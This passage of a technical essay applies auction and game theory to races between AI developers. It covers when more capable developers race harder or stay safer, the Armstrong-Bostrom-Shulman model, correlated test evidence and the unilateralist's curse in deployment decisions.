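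2. Multiply this payoff by the density of B's type given A's. Logarithms turn products into sums, and sums of supermodular functions are supermodular, so the product, $h(a,t,s)$, is log-supermodular. Here $t$ is A's type and $s$ is B's.
3. Integrate over $s$ to get A's expected payoff $U(a,t)$. This preserves log-supermodularity too.

The third step is the least obvious, because adding log-supermodular functions together does not generally give another one. Where payoffs are positive, it follows from writing the ratio of A's expected payoffs as a weighted average:

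$$\frac{U(a_H,t)}{U(a_L,t)}=\int \frac{h(a_H,t,s)}{h(a_L,t,s)}\;w(s\mid t)\,ds,\qquad w(s\mid t)=\frac{h(a_L,t,s)}{U(a_L,t)}.$$

The fraction inside the integral rises with both $t$ and $s$. The weights $w$ add up to one and shift towards higher values of $s$ as $t$ rises, so the average rises with $t$. If the high action is at least as good as the low action for a low type, the ratio is at least 1 for that type and therefore for every higher type.

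The fourth theorem suits races in which the payoff is a product, such as the value of a market multiplied by the chance of winning it and the chance that nothing goes wrong. It does not require complements, as the payoffs of 10, 12, 4 and 5 showed, but adding or subtracting a term can break its condition. If each of those payoffs were 10 higher, racing would raise them by 10 percent against a rival that holds back and by only 7 percent against one that races, so the payoff would no longer be log-supermodular. The analyst can remove a constant like this because it changes no one's choice, but cannot do the same with a cost that rises with effort.

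### When only the winner bears the cost

Athey's seventh theorem applies these ideas to auctions, and two of its cases correspond to opposite kinds of race. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and is the only one to pay, while in an all-pay auction the losers pay too.

For a race, let $t$ be the value of winning to a developer and $a$ the cost it accepts in order to win. If only the winner bears this cost, the developer's expected payoff is

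$$(t-a)\,P(a\mid t),$$

where $P(a\mid t)$ is its probability of winning. Suppose it raises $a$ from 2 to 4. If winning is worth 10, its profit from winning falls from 8 to 6, a loss of a quarter. If winning is worth 6, the profit falls from 4 to 2, a loss of half. The sacrifice is proportionally smaller for the higher type.

If types are affiliated, the probability of winning is also log-supermodular. A higher type expects stronger rivals, so it is less likely to win at any given $a$, but raising $a$ increases its chance of winning by a larger proportion than it would for a lower type. Both factors are therefore log-supermodular wherever the developer would profit from winning, so their product is too, and the single-crossing condition holds.

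This result covers any number of unequal developers, provided that each knows what winning is worth to it and is not too fond of risk. Athey also covers two developers when each one's estimate of the prize depends on the other's information. Her theorem does not establish whether the condition holds for three or more unequal developers whose estimates depend on each other's information in this way.

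Having a single winner also matters. If the market has room for two leaders among three developers, each developer needs to beat only one of the others, and the probability of winning need not be log-supermodular. Athey therefore assumes independent types for auctions of several identical items, even though only the winners pay.

Some kinds of correlation can also rule out a monotone equilibrium. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues constructed a first-price auction with two bidders and three possible values, in which a high value for one bidder makes a high value for the other less likely. This auction has no monotone equilibrium, even if the bidders can randomise. A race for a fixed stock of chips could have the same kind of correlation, since the best-supplied developer would expect a weak rival and might see little need to take risks.

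### When every developer bears the cost

If a developer bears the cost whether it wins or loses, its expected payoff is

$$t\,P(a\mid t)-a.$$

Here $t$ can also represent efficiency. A developer that makes twice as much progress per dollar is in the same position as one that values the prize twice as much. By raising its effort from $a_L$ to $a_H$, a developer gains

$$t\,\big[P(a_H\mid t)-P(a_L\mid t)\big]-(a_H-a_L).$$

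The term in square brackets is the probability that the extra effort turns a loss into a win. If types are independent, this probability is the same for every type, so the gain rises with $t$. Athey's theorem therefore guarantees a monotone pure-strategy equilibrium in all-pay auctions with independent types and risk-neutral or risk-averse bidders.

With affiliated types, the term in brackets can fall as $t$ rises, because a stronger developer expects a stronger rival, and a modest increase in effort may then be unlikely to change the outcome. In the winner-pays race, a developer that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to pay, but in the all-pay race it pays in full whether or not it wins.

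The two-tier table shows how this can reverse the ordering. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a low-tier developer and 2 to a high-tier one, and suppose that high-tier developers always outspend low-tier ones. A low-tier developer has a 0.7 chance of meeting another low-tier developer, so it is willing to spend up to $0.7\times1=0.7$ to beat one. A high-tier developer would therefore have to spend at least 0.7 to stay ahead of all low-tier rivals. But it has only a 0.3 chance of meeting one, so spending 0.7 gives it an expected benefit of $0.3\times2=0.6$. It would do better to spend nothing, so high-tier developers cannot always outspend low-tier ones in equilibrium.

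Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, worked out the equilibrium for contests with two tiers. Developers in the same tier randomise, so monotone play here means that a high-tier developer never spends less than a low-tier one. They found exactly one equilibrium in which all developers use the same strategy. When each developer knows what the prize is worth to it, that equilibrium is monotone if and only if

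$$v_H\,p_H\ \geq\ v_L\,p_L,$$

where $v_H$ and $v_L$ are the values of winning to the two tiers, and $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities each assigns to having only low-tier rivals. With the table's probabilities, $v_H$ must be at least $0.7/0.3$, or 2.33, times $v_L$. If the types were independent, any higher value would do. In the winner-pays race with values of 1 and 2, by contrast, low-tier developers accept a cost of 1 and high-tier developers accept between 1 and 1.7, so the ordering survives.

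When the condition fails, the two tiers' spending overlaps, but the overlap may be small. With values of 1 and 2, low-tier developers spend between 0 and 0.73 and high-tier developers between 0 and 2. When one of each competes, the low-tier developer outspends the high-tier one only about 5 percent of the time. With values of 1 and 1.2, this rises to 31 percent. Monotone play therefore fails most often when developers are nearly equal. Chi and colleagues found that when the equilibrium is not monotone, competition uses up the whole value of the prize, so even high-tier developers expect no profit.

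The condition is harder to meet with more developers, because a high-tier developer becomes less likely, relative to a low-tier one, to face only weak rivals. In the model of good and bad periods, the required ratio of values rises from 2.33 with two developers to 3.67 with three, and approaches 4.44 as the number of developers grows.

### As correlation approaches one

If a developer's own tier reveals its rival's tier almost perfectly, the race approaches one of complete information, in which both developers know that each values the prize at $v$. In that race, neither can settle on a definite level of spending. If one did, the other would spend slightly more, or nothing if outbidding cost more than the prize, and the first would then want to change its spending.

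In equilibrium, each developer randomises its spending so that the other is indifferent among all levels from 0 to $v$. If $F(a)$ is the probability that a rival spends less than $a$, then the expected payoff from spending $a$ is $vF(a)-a$, which must be the same at every level in this range. The payoff is zero at $a=0$, so $F(a)=a/v$, and all levels between 0 and $v$ are equally likely.

Two developers that value the prize at 2 then spend 1 each on average, and two that value it at 1 spend 0.5 each. Stronger pairs still spend more on average, but the first pair's total spending is lower than the second's about 15 percent of the time.

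### How much correlation is too much?

Correlation does not always destroy monotone play in all-pay races. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, found a sufficient condition for contests in which all the players start in the same position. Let $x$ be a developer's type and $y$ the type of its strongest rival. Write $v(x,y)$ for the expected value of the prize and $f(y\mid x)$ for the density of $y$ given $x$. A monotone equilibrium exists if

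$$\psi(x,y)=v(x,y)\,f(y\mid x)$$

rises with $x$ for every $y$. As a developer becomes more capable, the prize must gain value faster than any given type of rival becomes less likely. Each type then spends

$$\alpha(x)=\int_{-\infty}^{x} v(t,t)\,f(t\mid t)\,dt.$$

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose a developer of type $x$ spends the amount meant for type $z$. Its expected payoff is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{z}\big[\psi(x,y)-\psi(y,y)\big]\,dy.$$

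The term in brackets is positive when $y<x$ and negative when $y>x$, so the developer does best by choosing $z=x$, spending the amount meant for its own type.

Krishna and Morgan illustrate the condition with two players whose types lie between 0 and 1 and have the joint density $\tfrac{4}{5}(1+xy)$. The prize is worth $x$ to a player of type $x$. The condition holds, but the correlation between the types is only about 0.05.

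The condition is stricter if the race is a war of attrition, in which both sides keep spending until one quits, so the winner spends only as much as the loser. Krishna and Morgan replace $f(y\mid x)$ with the rate at which a rival of type $y$ quits, given that it has lasted that long. Any contest that meets this version also meets the all-pay version, but some contests meet only the all-pay version.

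Krishna and Morgan report an example by Robert Weber in which monotone play fails badly. Two developers' types are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2, and all such pairs are equally likely. A developer with type 0.99 knows its rival is in the lower range and almost certainly weaker, while one with type 1.01 knows its rival is in the upper range and almost certainly stronger. If each developer values the prize at its own type, a developer with type 0.99 spends 0.49 and one with type 1.01 spends only 0.01.

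No other equilibrium restores the ordering. Types are independent within the lower range, and Amann and Leininger (1996) proved that a broad class of all-pay auctions has exactly one equilibrium. Developers with types just below 1 must therefore spend nearly 0.5. In the upper range, a developer that is almost sure to lose has no reason to spend more than a trivial amount.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, He and colleagues state that all-pay auctions with affiliated types always have a monotone equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes. Weber's example has affiliated types and meets their other assumptions once the types are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but it has no monotone equilibrium. The error is in a step of the proof that averages over rivals' types as if their distribution did not depend on the developer's own type. That is correct for independent types, so the argument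 supports the result in that case but not for affiliated types in general.

Less is known about correlated contests with many types. According to Chi and colleagues, Rentschler and Turocy provide an algorithm that computes equilibria for two equally placed contestants and any finite number of types, whether or not play is monotone. Lu and Parreiras, they report, provide conditions for monotone play between two unequal contestants whose types vary continuously. An analyst can therefore often check a specific race, but no simple general rule covers all races.

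### Which costs of an AI race are sunk?

Training a model resembles an all-pay auction. A developer pays for computing power, electricity and researchers' time before it knows whether its model will lead, and it can't recover the money if a rival's model is better. Therefore, if capabilities are correlated, greater spending on training does not reliably indicate greater capability.

Reducing safety at deployment is closer to bidding in a first-price auction, because a developer that plans to release a model with little testing runs the resulting risk only if it releases the model. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for example, only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. Shortcuts during development are different, because they can lead to an accident or a theft even at a company that never takes the lead.

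An AI race differs from a first-price auction in that a disaster caused by the winner also hurts the losers. Athey's auction theorems allow a loser's payoff to depend on its own action and on everyone's types, but not on the winner's action. An analyst therefore has to check the single-crossing condition separately for a race with a shared disaster.

Many costs fall between the two extremes. A developer that loses one race can use its chips to train the next model or rent them out, so it loses only part of what it spent. Suppose a share $s$ of the cost is sunk and the winner alone bears the rest. Let $q$ be the probability that a rival is in the same tier, with both tiers equally common. If high-tier developers always race harder, low-tier developers compete up to the effort $B$ at which

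$$q\,\big[v_L-(1-s)B\big]=sB.$$

A high-tier developer will match that effort only if

$$(1-q)\,\big[v_H-(1-s)B\big]\ \geq\ sB.$$

Combining the two gives the smallest ratio of $v_H$ to $v_L$ at which play is monotone.

| Chance that the rival is in the same tier | No cost sunk | Half sunk | All sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.78 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.21 | 9 |

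Play stays monotone with sunk costs if types are independent, and with this kind of correlation if only the winner pays. When costs are sunk and types are correlated in this way, monotone play can require a very large gap between the tiers. For example, if a developer has a 0.7 chance of meeting a rival in the same tier and the prize is worth twice as much to the high tier, play is monotone as long as no more than about two thirds of the cost is sunk.

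The same developers may therefore follow a monotone rule for one choice but not another. A company that spends less on training than its competitors may be less capable, or it may be so capable that it suspects its competitors are capable too.

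## Do more capable developers race harder, and are they safer?

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that cuts safety suffers for it only if it wins. This favours monotone play, as it does in other races with this feature. "Racing harder" could mean having a higher race score or taking fewer precautions. When capabilities are independent, a more capable developer never has a lower score. Whether it is also safer depends on how its rivals' capabilities are distributed, on whether losers can cause disasters, and on whether capability is itself dangerous.

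### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Each of $n$ teams independently draws a capability $c$ uniformly from 0 to $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest race score, $c-s$, wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3.

The winner's technology works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not mind who succeeds, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

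The number $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the weakest team can therefore beat a fully cautious team of any capability. If $\mu$ is 5, cutting corners rarely makes up for a lack of capability.

### The equilibrium with private information

Suppose each team knows only its own capability $x$ and all teams use the same rule $s(x)$. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the score $x-s(x)$ rises with capability. The most capable team then always wins, so a team with capability $x$ wins with probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$.

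In equilibrium, no team can gain by cutting its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The cost of doing so is that the team is less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{x}{\mu}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The benefit is that it overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable. This raises its chance of winning by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(n-1)\,x^{n-2}}{(1-s'(x))\,\mu^{n-1}}.$$

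The term $1-s'(x)$ is the rate at which scores rise with capability. When it is small, scores are close together, and a team can overtake many rivals with a small cut in safety. A rival it only just overtakes has almost the same capability, and so almost the same safety level $s$. By winning in that rival's place, the team gets $s$ instead of $(1-e)s$, a gain of $es$.

Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

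$$e(n-1)\,s(x)=x\,(1-s'(x)),$$

and the solution is

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

capped at 1. The equation has other solutions, but they give the weakest teams safety levels below 0 or above 1.

A more capable team therefore splits its advantage between safety and speed. The table shows this split for the numbers of teams that Armstrong and colleagues plot, at two of the enmity levels they plot.

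| Enmity | Teams | Share of extra capability spent on safety | Capability at which a team is fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 5 |

In this equilibrium, more capable teams have higher scores and are safer, until they reach full safety. The most dangerous winner is a weak team whose rivals are even weaker.

The formula does not contain the maximum capability $\mu$. A team's safety matters only when it wins, and it wins only when all its rivals are weaker. In that case, the rivals' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and the team's own capability $x$, whatever the value of $\mu$.

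Weak teams take large risks even when enmity is very low. As $e$ approaches 0, $s(x)$ approaches $x$, so a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of about 0.5. The team barely minds losing, but scores are so close together that a little more caution would let many weaker, less safe rivals win.

### Why the score rises with capability

Armstrong and colleagues justify their assumption in a footnote, arguing that if extra capability lowered a team's chance of winning, the team would deliberately destroy some of it. This does not quite follow, because a team might prefer to win less often but more safely, and would then have no reason to destroy capability.

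The single-crossing property closes the gap, with an argument that their paper does not contain. Treat the score $a$ as the team's action, so that its safety level is $c-a$. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that a score of $a$ wins, and $W(a)$ the expected payoff from the cases in which a rival wins. The team's expected payoff is

$$U(a,c)=(c-a)\,P(a)+W(a).$$

Because capabilities are independent, neither $P$ nor $W$ depends on $c$, and therefore

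$$\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial a\,\partial c}=P'(a)\ \geq\ 0,$$

because a higher score never lowers the chance of winning. The payoff is supermodular in score and capability, which implies the single-crossing property.

At any given score, a more capable team is safer, and the extra safety benefits the team only if it wins. The expected benefit is therefore larger at scores that give a better chance of winning. If a higher score raises the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, each additional 0.1 of capability adds 0.02 to the team's gain from choosing the higher score.

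The range of possible scores also depends on capability. Safety must lie between 0 and 1, so a team with capability $c$ can choose only scores between $c-1$ and $c$, and both limits rise with $c$. Athey cites a lemma by Milgrom and Shannon showing that, under single crossing, the best choices rise when the type and the feasible range rise together.

More capable teams therefore have best replies with scores at least as high as those of less capable teams. This holds whatever strategies their rivals use, which is more than Athey's condition requires, and does not depend on capabilities being uniformly distributed.

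When $e=1$, the term $W(a)$ is zero and the payoff is $(c-a)P(a)$. This is the payoff in a first-price auction, with capability as the value, the score as the bid and safety as the profit from winning, so Athey's result for affiliated types also applies. When $e$ is below 1 and capabilities are correlated, a team's own capability is also evidence about how safe a winning rival would be, so $W$ depends on $c$ and the argument above is no longer sufficient.

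### When luck affects who wins

In this model the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for two competing states. They keep the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs, but a state with score $k_i$ beats one with score $k_j$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}.$$

The race's decisiveness, $m$, is how strongly a small lead in score raises the probability of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 52.5 percent of the time when $m=1$, 73 percent when $m=10$ and more than 99 percent when $m=50$. In the limit as $m$ grows, the leader always wins, as in the original model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology refines an existing one.

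Their first lemma uses a single-crossing argument to show that in any equilibrium with private information, the score strictly increases with capability. When luck partly decides the race, a higher score always improves the chance of winning, so $P'(a)$ is strictly positive. If two states with different capabilities chose the same score, the more capable one would gain more from raising it slightly, so the score could not be best for both. At full or zero safety, a state's score is at a limit that rises with capability, so the score rises too.

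Their second proposition gives the safety level. Let $F$ be the distribution function of a state's capability plus a random term that represents luck and shrinks as $m$ grows. They find a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which

$$s(x)=\min\left\{\frac{\int_{-\infty}^{x}F(c)^{e}\,dc}{F(x)^{e}},\ 1\right\}.$$

As $m$ grows without bound, luck disappears and $F(c)$ approaches $c/\mu$ between 0 and $\mu$. The formula becomes

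$$\frac{\int_0^x c^{e}\,dc}{x^{e}}=\frac{x}{1+e},$$

which is Armstrong and colleagues' solution for two teams.

For finite $m$, however, the formula is only an approximation. It uses $F(x)$ as the probability that a state with capability $x$ wins, which would be correct if both states chose the same safety level, but in equilibrium they generally choose different levels. If the stronger state uses part of its advantage to be safer, its lead in score is smaller than its lead in capability.

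The error is easy to see when $e=1$ and the states' capabilities are almost identical. A state then learns almost nothing from knowing its own capability, so its safety level should be the same as if it didn't know any state's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for that case gives $2/m$, but their private-information formula gives $2\ln 2/m$. With $m=4$, these are safety levels of 0.5 and about 0.35. The error doesn't affect the lemma about scores, but estimates of disaster risk that use the private-information formula are also approximate unless decisiveness is very high.

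Luck can also remove the incentive to take risks altogether. No state takes any risk if $em<1$. If a state at the least careful capability level cuts its safety by $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by a proportion of at most $m\varepsilon$. Its rival is at least as safe as it is, so winning in the rival's place is worth at most $e$. If its chance of winning was $p$, it gains at most $em\varepsilon p$ but loses $\varepsilon p$ from being less safe when it wins. Since $em<1$, the loss is larger, so the least careful states would want to be safer, unless every state is already fully safe.

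### Why a higher score need not mean more safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from their formula that safety rises with capability. They assume that capabilities are uniformly distributed, "without much loss of generality". That is fair for their result about scores, which needs only independence, but their result about safety depends on the shape of the distribution.

Safety is capability minus score, so it rises only if the score rises more slowly than capability. Single crossing in the score does not ensure this. Take $e=1$ and treat safety as the action, so that the payoff is

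$$s\,P(c-s),$$

where $P$ is now the distribution function of the highest rival score. This payoff is log-supermodular in safety and capability if $P$ is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm has a slope that never increases. The best safety level then rises with capability, or stays the same.

Log-concavity means that a small increase in score improves the chance of winning by a smaller proportion when the score is already high. If the highest rival score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, raising a developer's score from 0.2 to 0.3 increases its chance of winning by half, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 does so by only an eighth. A strong developer therefore gains proportionally less from cutting corners.

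A constructed example, from neither paper, shows what can happen without log-concavity. Suppose the highest rival score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the developer wins ties.

- With capability 1.4, it can choose full safety and score 0.4, which wins half the time, for a payoff of 0.5. To be certain of winning it must score 1, which leaves it with a safety level of 0.4 and a payoff of 0.4. It chooses full safety.
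- With capability 1.6, full safety is still worth 0.5. But it can now score 1 with a safety level of 0.6, for a payoff of 0.6. It chooses to cut safety.

The more capable developer has the higher score and is the more dangerous of the two. As capability increases past 1.5, the best safety level drops suddenly from 1 to 0.5, then climbs back to 1 at a capability of 2.

This is a best reply to rivals whose behaviour is fixed, not an equilibrium. But the same thing can happen in equilibrium when developers fall into two groups. Suppose two developers with $e=1$ draw capabilities independently from some continuous distribution, and the higher score always wins. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

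$$s(x)=x-E[\,y\mid y<x\,],$$

capped at 1. A developer's safety level is its average lead over the rivals that are weaker than it. Bagnoli and Bergstrom, who studied log-concave distributions, call this the "mean-advantage-over-inferiors function" and relate its rise or fall to log-concavity. It rises if the distribution function of capability is log-concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions. In the symmetric equilibrium of a fully decisive race, the same condition is enough for any level of enmity above 0 and any number of developers.

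Now suppose each developer is equally likely to be weak, with a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.1, or strong, with a capability drawn uniformly from 0.9 to 1.

| Capability | Score | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The strong group is safer than the weak group, but within the strong group, safety falls as capability rises. A developer at the bottom of the strong group wins only against weak rivals, which it can beat without taking much risk. A developer at the top can also beat strong rivals, but only by taking more risk. An AI industry with a few closely matched leaders far ahead of the rest might have this pattern. The most capable developer would then not be the most careful of the leaders.

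Correlation can make the drop in safety much steeper. In Weber's example, both developers' types lie in the same range, either 0 to 1 or 1 to 2. If the types are capabilities and $e=1$, a developer with capability 0.99 scores 0.495 and has safety 0.495, while one with capability 1.01 scores 1.005 and has safety 0.005. The scores are monotone, unlike spending in the all-pay version, but safety almost disappears at the bottom of the upper range.

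### When losers or capability itself can cause a disaster

So far, only the winner's safety level has mattered, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can contribute to a disaster. Overall safety then gives the winner's safety level a weight $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1 and the loser's a weight of $1-\gamma$. They find that the score still rises with capability, but the pattern of safety changes. When enmity is below 1, weak states have a reason to be careful even if they expect to lose, because their precautions reduce the risk of disaster if a rival wins. They conclude that states of moderately high capability become the most dangerous.

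A worked case shows the pattern. Let $e=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.75$, let capabilities be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that the higher score always wins. The same comparison of costs and benefits gives

$$s'(x)=1-\frac{0.5\,s(x)}{0.125+0.625\,x},\qquad s(0)=1.$$

The weakest state never wins, so it gains nothing from a higher score and chooses full safety. As capability increases, the safety level falls to 0.70 at a capability of 0.36, then rises to 0.88 at a capability of 1. Scores can therefore be monotone in capability while a developer of middling capability is the least safe, even when capabilities are independent and uniformly distributed.

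All these models also assume that capability helps a developer win and lets it take more precautions, without making the technology more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger comes from capability outpacing safety research. Two equally capable firms can both pause while their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, but race once they are well beyond it. Both firms' capabilities are part of the state of the game, so this is not a result about private information, but it reverses the pattern in Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium, where high capability lets developers be more cautious.

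A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows that a more capable developer can take more precautions without being safer. Suppose there are two developers with $e=1$, and let $s$ now measure only a developer's precautions. The winner avoids disaster with probability $s(1-c/2)$, so a more capable technology is harder to make safe. Each developer still chooses $s=c/2$, because the new factor $1-c/2$ multiplies its payoff by an amount it cannot change. A winner with capability 1.6 therefore takes four times the precautions of one with capability 0.4, but both avoid disaster with probability 0.16. A winner with capability 1 avoids it with probability 0.25.

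## What changes when the private information is about danger?

A developer's private information can also be evidence about whether a technology is safe. If higher types are more optimistic about safety and the higher action is to deploy, then under monotone play the most optimistic developers deploy, and they need not be the most capable.

Opinions about the danger differ widely. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if AI development goes ahead at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and tests 25 percent as a cautious alternative. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though for less specific scenarios. In Gan's model, coordination lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the full-speed probability is 75 percent, and by 21 points if it is 25 percent, so developers with different estimates of the danger will value restraint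 differently.

A danger is common if it comes from something all developers share, such as a training method that produces deceptive models. It is specific if it comes from one developer's system, such as a fault in a single training run. A rival's test results are evidence about a common danger but not about a specific one. In practice, dangers are partly common and partly specific. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that the risks of two firms' systems are positively correlated, because developers now build most AI systems in similar ways.

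### Learning from test results

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer runs a test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. After one bad result, a developer puts the probability of danger at 0.7. If it learns that a rival's independent test also went badly, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=0.845.$$

One good and one bad result cancel out, leaving the probability at 0.5. If the danger is specific to each system, the probability stays at 0.7 regardless of the rival's result.

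A shared danger also makes developers' types affiliated. A developer with a good result thinks the technology is probably safe, so it puts the chance that its rival also had a good result at 0.58 instead of 0.5.

### A threshold for deployment

Two developers now each run a finer test, which gives a score $x$ between 0 and 1. Scores have density $2x$ if the technology is safe and $2(1-x)$ if it is dangerous, so a developer with score $x$ puts the probability of safety at $x$. If the technology is safe, deploying is worth 1 more than holding back. If it is dangerous, the first deployment causes a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 1, and a second deployment does no further harm.

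The developers' deployment choices are complements, because a developer whose rival deploys can no longer prevent a disaster by holding back. A higher score for either developer also makes deployment more attractive. With affiliated types, the game therefore meets the conditions of Athey's third theorem, so it has an equilibrium in which each developer deploys when its score is high enough.

Suppose the rival deploys at scores of $k$ or more. If the technology is dangerous, the rival holds back with probability $1-(1-k)^2$, and only then does the developer's own deployment do any harm. A developer with score $k$ breaks even when

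$$k=(1-k)\left[1-(1-k)^2\right],$$

which gives $k=0.382$. A developer with no rival would deploy only at 0.5 or above. If the technology is dangerous, a lone developer deploys it 25 percent of the time, but at least one of the two rivals does so 62 percent of the time.

The equation has another solution, $k=0$, at which both developers deploy regardless of their scores because each expects the other to cause any disaster anyway. This equilibrium is unstable. If a developer expects its rival to hold back at scores below 0.05, its best reply is to hold back below 0.09, and further best replies raise this cutoff to 0.382.

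### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can deploy too often even if they don't compete. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If each member relies on its own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

If each of $N$ developers has an independent probability $p$ of wrongly judging a harmful system safe, the probability that at least one does so is

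$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 41 percent. No developer needs to be biased or reckless for this to happen, because the most optimistic judgment tends to be too optimistic even when the average is accurate.

The chance of a mistaken deployment depends on whether the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they are either all correct or all wrong, and the chance falls back to 10 percent, though no developer is left to object when the mistake happens.

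### Allowing for being the most optimistic

Auction theorists call a similar problem the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the winner is usually the one that overestimated it the most. A careful bidder therefore bids what the field would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rational developer could correct for this in the same way. In one of their examples, an agent acting alone should go ahead with an initiative if it estimates the value to be above zero. With two agents, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least as large as the typical error.

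The online essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* develops this reply using a result from the theory of jury voting. Suppose five developers care only about the common good and each has a test that is 70 percent accurate. A developer's decision matters only if none of the others deploys, and if they all follow their tests, that happens only when the other four had bad results. A developer with a good result should then put the probability of danger at 0.93 and hold back, so everyone following their own test is not an equilibrium.

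But if every developer held back regardless of its result, a developer would learn nothing from the others' restraint, and one with a good result should deploy after all. In the symmetric equilibrium, a developer with a good result randomises, deploying 42 percent of the time in this example. This lowers the chance that a dangerous system is deployed from 83 to 49 percent, but raises the chance that a safe system stays unused from almost zero to 18 percent. A majority vote would do better, with a 16 percent chance of each kind of mistake.

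Developers randomise here because a test with two possible results puts many of them in the same position. With the finer test, two developers who care only about the common good have a pure equilibrium in which each deploys when its score is two thirds or more.

### When rivalry weakens the correction

A developer can ignore the cases in which someone else deploys only if it does not care who deploys. Competing developers do care, because each wants a share of the market if the technology is safe.

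Let $r$ be the gain from deploying a safe technology when the rival also deploys it, compared with a gain of 1 when the rival holds back. At $r=0$ only the common good matters, and $r=1$ is the race with a threshold of 0.382. If falling behind a rival is worse than missing an open opportunity, $r$ is above 1. In the finer-test example, the threshold satisfies

$$r(1-k^2)=2-3k.$$

| Gain when the rival also deploys ($r$) | Lowest score at which a developer deploys | Chance that a dangerous technology is deployed |
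|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 89% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 100% |

Naive developers, who take their own scores at face value, would deploy at 0.5, and a dangerous technology would be deployed 44 percent of the time. Strategic developers are more careful than this when $r$ is below two thirds, but rivalry cancels their extra caution when $r$ reaches two thirds. Above that, they are less careful than naive developers, and from $r=2$ they ignore their evidence.

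Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who set aside his caution because he feared a rival. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started the British programme. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

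In two recent models of AI races, rivalry overrides caution without any private evidence. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that a catastrophe hurts both sides equally whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels when a side compares moving first with moving second, so a larger catastrophe does not deter the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though the technology has a negative expected value.

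Developers can also respond to the winner's curse by choosing when to deploy. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms competing to be the first to invest in a project that will work either for all of them or for none. If the project is bad, each firm's own tests eventually produce a failure, which the firm may be able to hide. A firm that finds itself first therefore waits for more evidence, because its rivals may have quietly given up. But if firms waited until they expected a profit, a rival would invest slightly earlier to take it, so in equilibrium they invest when they expect only to break even.

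This race has no pure equilibrium if failures can stay hidden. If two firms plan to invest on the same day, the one that wins is more likely to be facing a rival that has secretly dropped out, so each would prefer to invest just before that day. Athey's theorem does not apply, because all firms that have seen no failure by a given date have the same type, and that type has positive probability.

A firm has more reason to wait if it can learn about its own system's safety from a rival's deployment. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms can deploy early or run tests first, and an early deployment reveals whether that firm's system is safe. If the systems share the same risks and the firms' tests are poor, each may wait for the other to go first, and fewer deploy early than would maximise their joint profit. If the tests are good, a firm has less to learn from its rival, and the advantage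 of being first can make both deploy too soon. Correlated risks make this more likely, because a firm with a safe system then probably faces a rival whose system is also safe, so it wants a head start.

### Pooling evidence of danger

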